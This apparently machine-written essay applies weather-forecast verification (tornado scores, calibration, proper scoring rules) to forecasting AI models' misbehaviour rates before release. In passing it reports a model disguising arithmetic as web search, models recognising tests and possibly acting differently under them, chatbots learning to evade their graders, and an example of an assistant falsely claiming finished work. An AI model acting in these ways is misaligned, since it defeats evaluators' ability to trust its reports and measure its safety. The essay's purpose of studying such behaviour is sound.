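# Assuring AI behaviour by forecast verification

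## What it means to treat model behaviour as a forecast

Meteorologists have made a discipline of forecast verification, the practice of comparing forecasts with what later happened. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, an online guide from the World Meteorological Organization's joint working group on the subject, likens a forecast to an experiment, which nobody would call complete before learning its outcome. Meteorologists verify forecasts to find out how accurate they are, where they go wrong, and whether one forecasting system beats another. The guide says the methods apply easily in other fields.

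The safety of artificial intelligence (AI) is a candidate. A company about to release an AI model can state how often the model will misbehave once people use it, count the misbehaviour after release, and publish the two numbers side by side. After several releases the pairs of numbers form a record, and customers, regulators and the company's own staff can use it to judge how much the next statement is worth. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has tried this for twenty kinds of misbehaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report the trial and argue that the approach turns safety testing into "a checkable forecast". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind a chatbot.)

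### Proof and forecast

Suppose a firm gives its staff a chatbot that drafts and sends emails. The firm worries that the chatbot may send a message to a stranger or write something abusive.

An engineer can deal with the stray messages by putting an ordinary program between the chatbot and the mail server to enforce the rule that no message may go to an address outside the staff directory. This rule is a specification, an exact statement of what a system must or must not do. The engineer can then attempt a formal proof, a mathematical argument that the program obeys the rule whatever the chatbot writes. If the proof succeeds and its assumptions hold, nobody needs to count stray emails.

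Nobody has defined abusive language mathematically, and the same words may be banter between friends but harassment from a manager. The developer can still forecast that about 40 replies in every 100,000 will contain harassment, and somebody can then count how many do. The forecast may be wrong, and even if it is right, the developer should expect some abusive replies.

Computer scientists call the first approach formal verification, though verification in meteorology involves no proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most ambitious version for AI. It calls for three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, relative to the world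 model. The paper's definition also allows a proven upper limit on the probability of harm, so formal verification can give probabilities, as forecasting does. But a proven limit is justified by its derivation, whereas a forecast is justified only once someone has checked it against events.

No one can yet prove how today's leading models will behave in general. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), formal methods give a complete guarantee under stated assumptions, but current techniques cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems behave. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation meeting, similarly distinguishes worst-case guarantees from probabilistic ones. It judges probabilistic guarantees more feasible for complex systems, partly because evaluators can check them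 by sampling.

Dalrymple and colleagues do not think sampling is enough, and their objection applies to forecasts as much as to tests. They imagine a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in. One may conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, although a car that fails on average once in a million miles would still complete that distance without failing about 37% of the time. But if other drivers grow used to such cars and start to cut in front of them, the estimate no longer holds. Every estimate from a sample assumes that the future will resemble the sample. Verification does not remove this assumption, but it does reveal, after release, when the assumption is false.

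They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They fairly use this to argue for theory, but the evidence that the theory worked is a count of collapsed bridges.

### Models, systems and graders

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculations. Developers set the strengths of its connections, called weights, by training it on examples. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Software picks one at random according to those probabilities (a step called sampling), adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is finished. Because of sampling, the same prompt (the text a user types in) can produce a civil reply one time and a rude one the next, so a rate, such as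 how often the replies are rude, describes the model's behaviour better than a plain yes or no.

How much the answers vary depends on the task. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of variation: differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. *New Report*, a summary of the work by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example. A group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. Their answers to any single table question were fairly consistent, but their answers to any single logic question were less so, a difference the average does not show.

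The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages by which a model reaches the public. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. In post-training, they refine it with chosen examples and with rewards for desirable outputs, typically alternating between refining and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then combine the model with other components into a system, as ChatGPT combines the model GPT-5 with a chat window, content processing and access to the web. In deployment, people use the system for real purposes. Most of the evaluations, or tests, relevant to a release come before deployment.

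If developers adjust a model until it passes certain tests, passing those tests is weak evidence for forecasting its other behaviour. Some misbehaviour also depends more on the system the model runs in than on the model itself. For example, Williams and colleagues describe "calculator hacking", which appeared with GPT-5.1 and was only possible because the model had a web browser. The model used the browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search.

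A grader is a person or a model that labels whether a response shows a given misbehaviour, and the prevalence of that misbehaviour is the share of responses labelled as showing it. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues drew about 700,000 items from real use and had another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grade them, because a human team could not have read that many items twenty times each. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in every 10,000 would add 10 per 100,000 to the measured prevalence, which for self-harm content was only 3.7 per 100,000. Rain gauges also make errors, and JWGFVR acknowledges that meteorologists mostly ignore them. This does little harm when observation errors are much smaller than forecast errors, but that condition may not hold for rare misbehaviour.

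### Why a test score is not yet a forecast

Developers usually report safety as a score on a benchmark, which *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) compares to a standardised test. If a model gives acceptable answers to 98% of the questions, that figure describes only its past answers. It is not a prediction about a specified group of users or conversations over a specified period, so no later event could show it to be wrong.

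Keller and colleagues partly fix this. They distinguish accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the wider set of similar questions, and show that claims about the wider set need wider margins of error. Two models may differ clearly on the benchmark but not detectably across the wider set. Users, however, may ask questions that are not similar to the benchmark's. Alan Chan's essay for the research organisation GovAI, *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, starts from the point that a released model receives a far wider range of requests than any laboratory can supply.

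OpenAI's own figures show how much a model's test score can differ from its rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use. The company keeps a collection of "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. On the harassment prompts, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies 21% of the time. In ordinary use, the measured prevalence of harassment was 63.4 per 100,000 replies, about 330 times lower. The 21% is not wrong, since the prompts were deliberately hard, but the rate in ordinary use can't be inferred from it. The results for extremist content are more troubling because the scores did not reflect changes in real use. Four successive models scored zero on the challenging prompts, while the rate in real use went from 0.1 per 100,000 to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6.

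Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would produce 36.5 harassing replies per 100,000 in ChatGPT traffic from the seventh to the twenty-first day after release. They got this number by having the model answer recent real conversations, cut off before the reply, and fixed it before looking at the outcome. The prediction was too low by a factor of about 1.7. We know this only because they had specified the traffic, the dates and the method of counting in advance.

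### Three things that go by the name of forecast

The harassment figure is a rate that a developer gives for a whole deployment. People also use "forecast" for a prediction about a single answer, and for the confidence a model states in its own reply. These three uses are easy to confuse, and evidence for one kind of forecast doesn't support the others.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Casares et al., 2023) uses six imaginary self-driving systems to show how an overall rate differs from a prediction about a single case. All six have the same expected performance, 62.5%, but one does worse on more winding roads, another does worse in thicker fog, and two fail in no simple pattern. A manufacturer's forecast of 62.5% would be correct for all six, but it wouldn't help a passenger about to set off into fog, who needs a prediction for that journey in that weather. A person could make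 this prediction, or a separate program trained on the system's past successes and failures.

A forecast may also come from the system itself, as stated confidence. For example, a chatbot might answer that the train leaves at 9:40 and add that it is 80% sure. To check such statements, evaluators can collect many answers given with 80% confidence and see whether about 80% of them are correct. This agreement, called calibration, is useful, but it concerns the truth of answers. Perfectly calibrated confidence about train times does not limit how often a chatbot harasses its users. For a decision about release, the rate forecast by the developer matters most, because it covers everyone the release will reach and because an identifiable party has to answer for it.

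An AI system's developer or an outside evaluator forecasts how the system will behave, as a weather service forecasts rain. This is different from using an AI system to forecast hurricanes, elections or share prices.

### From weather to AI

We can apply the concepts of weather verification to model behaviour, using the harassment forecast for GPT-5.4 as an example. A baseline is a simple forecast that a good one should beat. Meteorologists call the improvement over the baseline "skill". They distinguish it from accuracy because even a poor forecaster can be accurate where the weather is easy to predict.

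| Part | Weather | AI | Harassment, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Chance of rain tomorrow in a named city | Rate of a misbehaviour for a named model, product and period | 36.5 per 100,000 replies |
| Observation | Rain gauge reading | Graders' count in a sample of real use | 63.4 per 100,000 |
| Baseline | Same as today (persistence), or the long-run average (climatology) | Same rate as the previous model | 56.0 per 100,000 |
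| Score | Measure of the gap between forecasts and observations | The same, across many kinds of misbehaviour | Baseline did better |
| Archive | Stored forecasts and observations | Dated public deposit of forecasts, later joined by outcomes | Deposit of 6 March 2026, revised 20 April |

The baseline is the row most often missing from tests of AI models. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would produce harassment as often as GPT-5.2 would have been more accurate than the forecast, which was off by a factor of 1.7. Without that comparison, the forecast's error might seem respectable.

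The archive makes the exercise useful for governance. Chan proposes that a regulator ask developers to predict how their models will do on further tests, then score the predictions. The regulator would put less trust in the safety claims of developers who predict badly, and demand more testing or closer monitoring from them. He also notes that if all developers predict about equally badly, a regulator would learn little from scoring each of them separately. Finding out whether they do would require a record covering several developers.

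The comparison with weather forecasting is doubtful in three respects. First, some disastrous model behaviours are too rare to count before release. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Second, observing a storm does not change it, but a model that detects a test may behave differently in it. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish tests from real use, it correctly identified at least 98.9% of the material from traditional tests. Third, anyone can measure rainfall, but outsiders cannot check a developer's forecast because the conversations needed to do so are in private logs.

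## How weather forecasts are checked

Weather services check their forecasts with a routine that needs little mathematics. They pair each forecast with an observation for the same place and time, count the pairs in a table, and check whether a simple baseline would have done better. Then they break the results down by season, region or kind of weather, and repeat the process year after year. An 1884 dispute about tornado forecasts showed why most of these steps are needed.

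### Finley's tornado forecasts

*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes experimental forecasts that Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps made in the spring of 1884 for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Twice a day he judged from weather maps whether conditions in each district were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually over the next eight hours.

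To check the forecasts, Finley had to reduce both his words and the weather to yes or no. He treated "favourable" as a forecast of a tornado, although favourable conditions don't always produce one. He counted a tornado forecast as correct only if the funnel cloud's path lay clearly inside the district during the stated hours. He also admitted that his 800 or so reporting stations could not cover so much country, and that some reports were still missing when he wrote. A few of his apparent false alarms may therefore have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported.

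Over the three months, the pairs of forecasts and observations fall into four groups:

| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct negatives) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported the percentage of forecasts that were correct. For the whole table this is (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anybody could have beaten Finley by forecasting "no tornado" every time, which would have been right on 2,752 occasions out of 2,803, or 98.2%.

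Gilbert argued that Finley's mistake was to treat the two kinds of forecast as equally difficult. Tornadoes are rare, so "no tornado" is nearly always right, and the 2,680 easy successes far outnumber all the other results in the table.

### Hit rate, false alarms and the scores of Gilbert and Peirce

The obvious remedy is to count only the tornadoes and the tornado forecasts. Finley forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes that occurred, a hit rate of 55%. No tornado followed 72 of his 100 tornado forecasts, a false alarm ratio of 72%. Either figure alone can mislead, because a forecaster can get a perfect hit rate by forecasting a tornado every day, and can keep false alarms down by forecasting one only when a funnel cloud is already in sight.

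Gilbert wanted a single number that took account of both. He left out the correct negatives and divided the hits by the number of occasions on which a tornado was forecast or observed: 28 / (28 + 72 + 23) = 0.228. If Finley had made his 100 tornado forecasts at random over the 2,803 occasions, he could have expected 100 × 51 / 2,803, or about 1.8 hits. To allow for this luck, Gilbert then subtracted 1.8 from the top and bottom of the fraction, which gives 26.2 / 121.2 = 0.216.

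The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a different score that November. He supposed that an infallible forecaster makes a fraction *i* of the forecasts and that a guesser makes the rest, saying "tornado" with probability *q* whatever the weather. The chance that a tornado is forecast is then *i* + (1 − *i*)*q* when one comes and (1 − *i*)*q* when none comes. The difference between these is *i*. Peirce's score is therefore the hit rate minus the share of tornado-free occasions that had a false alarm: 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523.

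| Measure | Finley | Never forecasting a tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.966 | 0.982 |
| Hit rate | 0.549 | 0 |
| False alarm ratio | 0.720 | undefined (no alarms) |
| Gilbert's score | 0.216 | 0 |
| Peirce's score | 0.523 | 0 |

Gilbert's and Peirce's scores are both zero for a forecaster who never forecasts a tornado, as they should be, but they differ widely for Finley's forecasts. Peirce's score divides his 72 false alarms by 2,752 quiet occasions, so they hardly affect it, whereas Gilbert's compares them directly with his 28 hits. JWGFVR warns that for rare events Peirce's score comes close to being the hit rate alone. Suppose Finley had issued 500 tornado forecasts instead of 100 and caught 45 of the 51 tornadoes. His Peirce score would have risen to 0.72 while his Gilbert score fell to 0.07, with 91% of his alarms false. Whether that would have been an improvement depends on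 how much a false alarm harms the people who hear it, which no formula can determine.

The mathematician M. H. Doolittle, who proposed his own measure, doubted that one should average such different forecasts at all. He wrote that correcting mixed percentages for chance "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". This is a good reason to publish the four counts along with any score, because readers can then work out whichever measure matters.

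Gilbert's objection also applies to a claim that an AI system is "99.9% safe". If the claim means that 99.9% of replies are harmless, it allows 100 harmful replies in every 100,000. The baseline harassment rate for GPT-5.4 was 56 per 100,000, so a new model that was 99.9% free of harassment would produce harassing replies almost twice as often as the old one. The claim might instead mean that a monitor, a program that labels each reply harmful or harmless, is correct 99.9% of the time. At GPT-5.4's measured rate of 63.4 harassing replies per 100,000, a program that labelled every reply harmless would be 99.94% accurate but would miss all the harassment.

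### Baselines and skill

"Never a tornado" is a good baseline because it is hard to beat on accuracy. Meteorologists usually choose persistence (same as today) or climatology (the long-run average for the place and season). *How "Good" is a Forecast?* (1972), from the archive of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, adds the forecasts of another office as a third baseline. Persistence is hard to beat an hour ahead in settled weather but easy to beat a week ahead. Climatology does not use today's weather, so it does no worse at long range than at short.

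Skill is the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that the forecaster achieved:

skill = (forecast's score − baseline's score) / (perfect score − baseline's score)

A skill of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means no better than the baseline, and a negative number means worse. In a run of ten daily temperatures from JWGFVR's guide, the forecasts for the last nine days missed by 2.4°C on average. Repeating the previous day's temperature (persistence) would have missed by 4.6°C, and forecasting an assumed long-run average of 14°C every day (climatology) would have missed by 4.8°C. The skill is therefore 0.46 against persistence and 0.49 against climatology.

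Whether a forecaster appears skilful can depend on the baseline. Finley's skill is 0.36 if we measure his accuracy against random forecasts with the same number of alarms, but −0.86 if we measure it against always forecasting "no tornado". Meteorologists seldom regard random guessing as the best baseline, because hardly anyone without a forecast would guess at random.

A baseline must also be something a person could have used at the time. In 1889 H. H. Clayton, who analysed forecasts from the Blue Hill Observatory in Massachusetts, objected that Gilbert had calculated the effect of luck from the number of tornadoes in the months being tested, which nobody knew beforehand. Clayton wanted to use the frequency from earlier years. He argued that people ought to know their local climate and that a forecast is useful only when it improves on that knowledge.

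The previous model's measured rate of misbehaviour passes Clayton's test, because a developer has it before the new model comes out. For harassment by GPT-5.4, the developer's forecast was off by 26.9 per 100,000 and the previous rate was off by 7.4, so the skill is about −2.6. It would be unfair to judge a method on that number, because skill scores are unstable in small samples and this one comes from a single pair in which the baseline happened to come close.

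### Breaking results down and repeating them

A single figure for three months also hides how the forecasts varied. Finley's counts by month and by length of forecast allow a closer look:

| Forecasts | Tornado forecasts | Followed by a tornado | Accuracy of all forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, 8 hours | 43 | 6 (14%) | 94.3% |
| April, 8 hours | 25 | 11 (44%) | 98.2% |
| May, 8 hours from 3 p.m. | 10 | 8 (80%) | 98.6% |
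| May, 16 hours from 7 a.m. | 22 | 3 (14%) | 95.2% |

Accuracy barely varies, but the share of alarms that came true ranges from 14% to 80%. In May, Finley's afternoon forecasts, which looked eight hours ahead, were far better than his morning forecasts, which looked sixteen hours ahead. This is useful for a forecaster to know, though ten afternoon alarms are too few to prove much. JWGFVR recommends dividing results into groups of similar cases if each group is large enough to give reliable results.

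Pooling forecasts can also make a forecaster with no skill appear skilful. Suppose it rains on 90% of days in one town and on 10% in another. A forecaster who always predicts rain for the first town and dry weather for the second will be right 90% of the time. A baseline that ignores the difference between the towns will be right only 50% of the time, because it rains on half the days overall. Against that baseline, the forecaster's skill appears to be 0.8, but measured against each town's own climate, it is zero. Pooling forecasts of common and rare kinds of AI misbehaviour creates the same problem, because a developer can correctly predict that harassment will be more frequent than self-harm content without knowing anything about the new model.

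Checking forecasts over several seasons reduces the risk of being misled by a lucky or unlucky one. A later critic applied Gilbert's score to Finley's forecasts for June 1885 and got 0.14, down from 0.216. Cooley, Zbar and colleagues, in *National Weather Service Public Forecast Verification Summary April 1973 to March 1978*, found gradual improvement in US temperature and rain forecasts between 1973 and 1977. Yet the percentage of correct rain forecasts rose sharply in 1976 and fell back in 1977 to its 1975 level, so a comparison of two consecutive years could have shown either a sharp improvement or a decline, depending on the years chosen.

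### Rain probabilities and the reliability diagram

Finley could not express doubt in his yes-or-no table. A forecaster can express doubt by giving a probability, but a single outcome can't then show whether the forecast was right, because a 30% chance of rain is compatible with both a wet day and a dry one. Verifiers therefore check calibration over many days.

Here is an invented record of 500 days:

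| Stated chance of rain | Days | Days with rain | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| 30% | 100 | 32 | 32% |
| 50% | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| 70% | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% |

A reliability diagram plots the last column against the first. If the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, every point would lie on the diagonal, where the stated chance equals the observed frequency. In this record, the 10% point lies above the diagonal and the 70% and 90% points lie below it. It rained more often than the low forecasts stated and less often than the high ones, so the forecaster is overconfident. These errors nearly cancel in the overall average, since the stated probabilities add up to 186 wet days and there were 183.

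The diagram also shows resolution, the extent to which outcomes differ when forecasts differ. Our overconfident forecaster has high resolution, since rain fell on 15% of the days in the lowest group and 75% of those in the highest. A forecaster who said 37% every day would be almost perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone choose a dry day. A good forecaster needs both calibration and resolution. Poor calibration is easier to correct, because a user who knows the overconfident forecaster's record can read "90%" as "75%".

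The number of days used to calculate each point also matters. If the forecaster had said 90% on only four days and it had rained on three, the observed frequency would again be 75%. But even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see at least one dry day among four such days about a third of the time.

Weather forecasters took some time to become well calibrated. In 1951, eight professionals in Salt Lake City made 1,095 rain forecasts with probabilities attached, and the probabilities were too high through most of the range. The forecasters may have been protecting themselves, since people mind unexpected rain more than a dry day when rain was forecast. The US Weather Bureau began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965, and its figures from April 1967 to March 1968 became a classic demonstration that forecasters can be well calibrated. A quarter of the data, which closely resembled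 the rest, contained more than 16,800 forecasts for each of three successive periods. The stated probability and the observed frequency differed by an average of 3 percentage points for the nearest period and 5 for the furthest. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, likewise concluded from American experience that forecasters can give reliable probabilities.

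Calibration depends on how the event is defined as well as on the forecaster. In Hartford, Connecticut, it was unclear whether forecasters meant to count a "trace" of rain, which is less than a hundredth of an inch. Their 3,174 six-hour forecasts were well calibrated when traces counted as rain, but too high when they did not. Their 2,936 twelve-hour forecasts were too low when traces counted, and well calibrated when they did not. An AI developer will have the same difficulty if it does not specify whether a mild insult counts as harassment.

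### Ensembles and rank histograms

Weather services get many of their probabilities from an ensemble, a set of computer forecasts for the same time that differ slightly in their starting conditions or in how the model works. If 15 of 50 members produce rain, the raw forecast is a 30% chance. The spread of the members is meant to represent the forecast's uncertainty, and verifiers use a rank histogram to check whether it does.

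Suppose an ensemble has nine members. Each day, the verifier lists their nine temperatures from lowest to highest, which leaves ten slots for the observed temperature: below all nine, between two neighbours, or above all nine. If the spread is right, the observation is equally likely to land in any slot, and a histogram of the slots over many days is flat. The observation should then fall outside the whole range on about 20% of days. If it falls outside on 45%, the histogram is U-shaped and the ensemble is too narrow. A hump in the middle means the ensemble is too wide, and a lopsided histogram means the ensemble's forecasts are too warm or too cold.

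A poor forecast can still produce a flat histogram. If the climate had not changed, nine temperatures drawn at random from the same date in past years would produce one, but they would contain no information specific to tomorrow.

A developer could use the method by estimating a new model's rate of each misbehaviour from ten different weeks of past conversations. Ten estimates, put in order, leave eleven slots where the measured rate could fall, and two of those are outside the range of the estimates. For twenty kinds of misbehaviour, about four measured rates should therefore fall outside. If twelve did, the estimates would probably be too close together. The check would be rough, because one change in how people use the product could push many rates in the same direction.

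### Murphy's three kinds of goodness

Everything so far concerns the match between forecasts and events. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, called this match "quality" and distinguished it from two other things people mean by a good forecast. Consistency is the match between the forecast and what the forecaster believes. Value is the benefit people get from using the forecast to make decisions.

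The Salt Lake City forecasters may have believed 40% and said 60% to avoid complaints, in which case they lacked consistency, but outsiders can rarely tell. Brooks and Doswell (1996) left consistency out of their assessment of forecasts because they could say nothing about it. An AI developer has a commercial reason to announce a lower rate of misbehaviour than its staff expect. If the actual rate then turned out to be higher than announced, that would not show whether the staff had been mistaken or the company had understated their estimate. Verifiers can choose a score that forecasters expect to do best on by reporting what they believe, as the next section explains.

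The quality of a forecast can easily differ from its value. JWGFVR's example of high quality with little value is a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. A computer model's prediction of scattered thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots scores badly, yet it may be just what a forecaster needs to warn the public. Finley's forecasts were less accurate than "never a tornado", but they could still have been worth more. Of his 100 alarms, 28 came true, so a district that acted on all of them would have gained overall if heeding a correct warning saved more than about 3.6 times the cost of taking precautions.

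Murphy also found that better quality does not always bring greater value when quality is measured by a single number. A forecast of AI behaviour has value if it changes what somebody does, such as delaying a release or adding a safeguard, so even a very accurate forecast of a harmless quirk has almost no value.

### Weather models trained on a score

Until recently, nearly all computer forecasts came from equations of physics. Since about 2022, several groups have produced competitive forecasts with machine learning models, which learn from past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. The World Meteorological Organization's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) reports on a workshop of more than 200 experts, held that October under the organization's working groups. Verifiers used to score forecasts after they were finished, but many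 developers of AI models now use the same scores in training, so the choice of score shapes the forecasts. Training on some scores makes forecasts too smooth, while training on others makes them predict too much rain.

Training on squared error produces smooth forecasts because averaging the possible outcomes lowers the expected error. Suppose a storm is equally likely to strike either of two towns, and will bring winds of 100 km/h to the one it strikes and 20 km/h to the other. A model that picks a town will be exactly right half the time and wrong by 80 km/h in both towns the other half, for an average squared error of 3,200. A model that forecasts 60 km/h for both will always be wrong by 40 km/h, for a squared error of 1,600. The second forecast scores better, although it describes weather that cannot happen and gives neither town warning of a 100 km/h wind.

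Something similar may have affected forecasts of Storm Ciarán, which struck Britain and other parts of Europe in November 2023. Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) write in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems* that the AI models generally got the storm's track right but underestimated its winds. The AI models also reproduced the storm's smaller, damaging features less well than physics-based models of similar resolution.

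Smoothing can be avoided. Ben-Bouallègue (2026), in *What is a realistic forecast?*, explains that the conflict arises when a model must give a single value, because making its forecasts as variable as real weather can then worsen its squared error. When the forecast is a probability and is scored suitably, better calibration improves the score. In the example, a forecaster could give each town a 50% chance of 100 km/h winds, which is both honest and useful. Bröcker and colleagues report that newer AI ensembles show very little smoothing.

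A forecast can score well and still have faults, and Ben-Bouallègue proposes checking three kinds of realism separately. Functional realism, which ordinary scores measure, is how close each forecast is to what was observed. Structural realism means that forecasts have the same statistical properties as observations over time, so that strong winds are as strong and as frequent as in nature. Physical realism means that a forecast is possible under the laws of physics. A forecast that matched every observation would have all three, but a physically possible forecast can still put a storm in the wrong country.

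Testing physical realism means looking for forecasts of weather that could not occur, however well the forecasts score on average. Ben-Bouallègue calls this falsification. It matters most for what he calls hallucinations, which are features that look statistically plausible but that anyone who understands the weather can recognise as mistakes. Experts usually find these by reading individual forecasts. Whether physical realism can be quantified is still disputed.

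Bröcker and colleagues leave open whether it is circular to train a model on a score and then judge it by the same score, and whether it would be unfair to judge it by a different one. Circularity seems the more serious worry for users, since they are affected by the weather rather than the score. Bröcker and colleagues also observe that anyone who supplies forecasts has an incentive to overrate them, and can do so even with objective scores by choosing variables and periods on which the system does well. They want AI models to face tests on which they do badly, but admit that it is hard to know in advance which tests those are. Skilled people typically find faults such as rain over a desert by looking at maps.

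An AI developer's checks can be circular in the same way. If the developer trains a chatbot to avoid replies that a grader flags, then uses the same grader to measure misbehaviour, the measured rate may fall because the chatbot has learned to misbehave in ways the grader misses. A second grader not used in training would be a partial check, as would having people read a sample of the replies that the first grader passed.

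## Choosing a score that rewards honesty

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a forecaster has stated what it believes, but they can score it with a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster expects to do best by being honest. According to Waghmare and Ziegel's *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Glenn Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", in 1950. John McCarthy clearly stated the general condition for such a score in 1956.

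### Proper and improper scores

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but is free to announce any probability *p*. The score is a penalty, so lower is better. The forecaster's expected penalty is

*q* × (penalty if the event happens) + (1 − *q*) × (penalty if it does not)

The score is proper if no announcement gives a lower expected penalty than *p* = *q*, and strictly proper if every other announcement gives a higher one.

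The Brier score of a single forecast is (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Its expected value is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q* = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster's announcement, *p*, doesn't affect *q*(1 − *q*). The other part, (*p* − *q*)², is zero when *p* = *q* and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. This second part is also the amount that dishonesty adds to the expected penalty. For example, a forecaster who believes 30% and announces 10% adds 0.2², or 0.04.

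The log score is −ln *p* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. The slope of its expected value is (*p* − *q*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)), which is negative when *p* is below *q* and positive when *p* is above it. The expected score is therefore lowest only at *p* = *q*, so the log score is strictly proper too.

Absolute error, the plain distance between *p* and *y*, looks just as reasonable, but it is improper as a score for probabilities. Its expected value is *q* + (1 − 2*q*)*p*, a straight line. If *q* is below one half the line slopes upwards, and the forecaster does best by announcing zero. Here are the expected penalties for a forecaster who believes 30%:

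| Announced probability | Absolute error | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 30% (honest) | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

If an event has a 30% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 0% instead of 30% cuts the expected absolute error from 0.42 to 0.30. A forecast of 0% minimises this error for any event with a probability below one half, and nearly every kind of chatbot misbehaviour occurs in far fewer than half of replies. A developer scored by absolute error on each reply would therefore get the best expected score by forecasting that its model never misbehaves.

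Lindgren (2026) explains in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* that absolute error is the right score for a forecast of the median, the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. For a yes-or-no event, the median is the likelier answer, but for a rate it can be misleadingly reassuring. Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that a model will produce 10 abusive replies per 100,000 and a 20% chance that it will produce 100. The median is 10 and the average is 28, so the developer would minimise its expected absolute error by announcing 10 and its expected squared error by announcing 28.

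A developer may also state a margin of error, which the score must then take into account. Lindgren describes an early attempt to penalise vagueness by adding the forecaster's stated variance (the square of its stated standard deviation, a measure of spread) to the squared error. The resulting score is improper. A forecaster that expects 40 with a standard deviation of 10 has an expected penalty of 100 + 100 if it states that standard deviation, but only 100 if it states zero. The Dawid–Sebastiani score corrects this by dividing the squared error by the stated variance and adding the variance's logarithm. The same forecaster's expected penalty is then 5.6 if it states the true standard deviation of 10, 7.2 if it states 5, and 100 if it states 1.

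Proper scores stay proper when they are averaged, multiplied by a positive constant or increased by a constant. A skill score is therefore proper if its baseline is fixed beforehand, but generally not if the baseline is calculated from the outcomes themselves. This is another reason for Clayton's rule that a baseline must be something a person could have used at the time.

### Murphy's decomposition

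A Brier score on its own does not tell a forecaster what to improve. Murphy showed in 1973 how to split it:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

The verifier groups the forecasts by stated probability. Reliability is the squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each group, averaged over all forecasts. Despite its name, it measures error, so lower is better. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall frequency, averaged in the same way. Higher resolution is better. Uncertainty is *f*(1 − *f*), where *f* is the overall frequency of the event.

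Imagine an evaluator who looks at 1,000 programming tasks and forecasts, for each, the chance that an AI assistant will falsely claim to have finished it:

| Stated chance | Tasks | False claims | Observed frequency | Share of reliability | Share of resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 30 | 5% | 0.6 × 0.05² = 0.00150 | 0.6 × 0.13² = 0.01014 |
| 30% | 300 | 90 | 30% | 0 | 0.3 × 0.12² = 0.00432 |
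| 80% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0.1 × 0.20² = 0.00400 | 0.1 × 0.42² = 0.01764 |
| All | 1,000 | 180 | 18% | 0.00550 | 0.03210 |

Uncertainty is 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.1476, so the Brier score is 0.0055 − 0.0321 + 0.1476 = 0.1210. Scoring the 1,000 forecasts one at a time gives the same number.

An evaluator who said 18% for every task would have scored 0.1476, so this evaluator has a skill of 0.18. Most of the calibration error comes from the hundred tasks marked 80%. If the evaluator said 60% for those and 5% for the easy ones, its score would improve to 0.1155. It could improve further only by telling tasks apart better.

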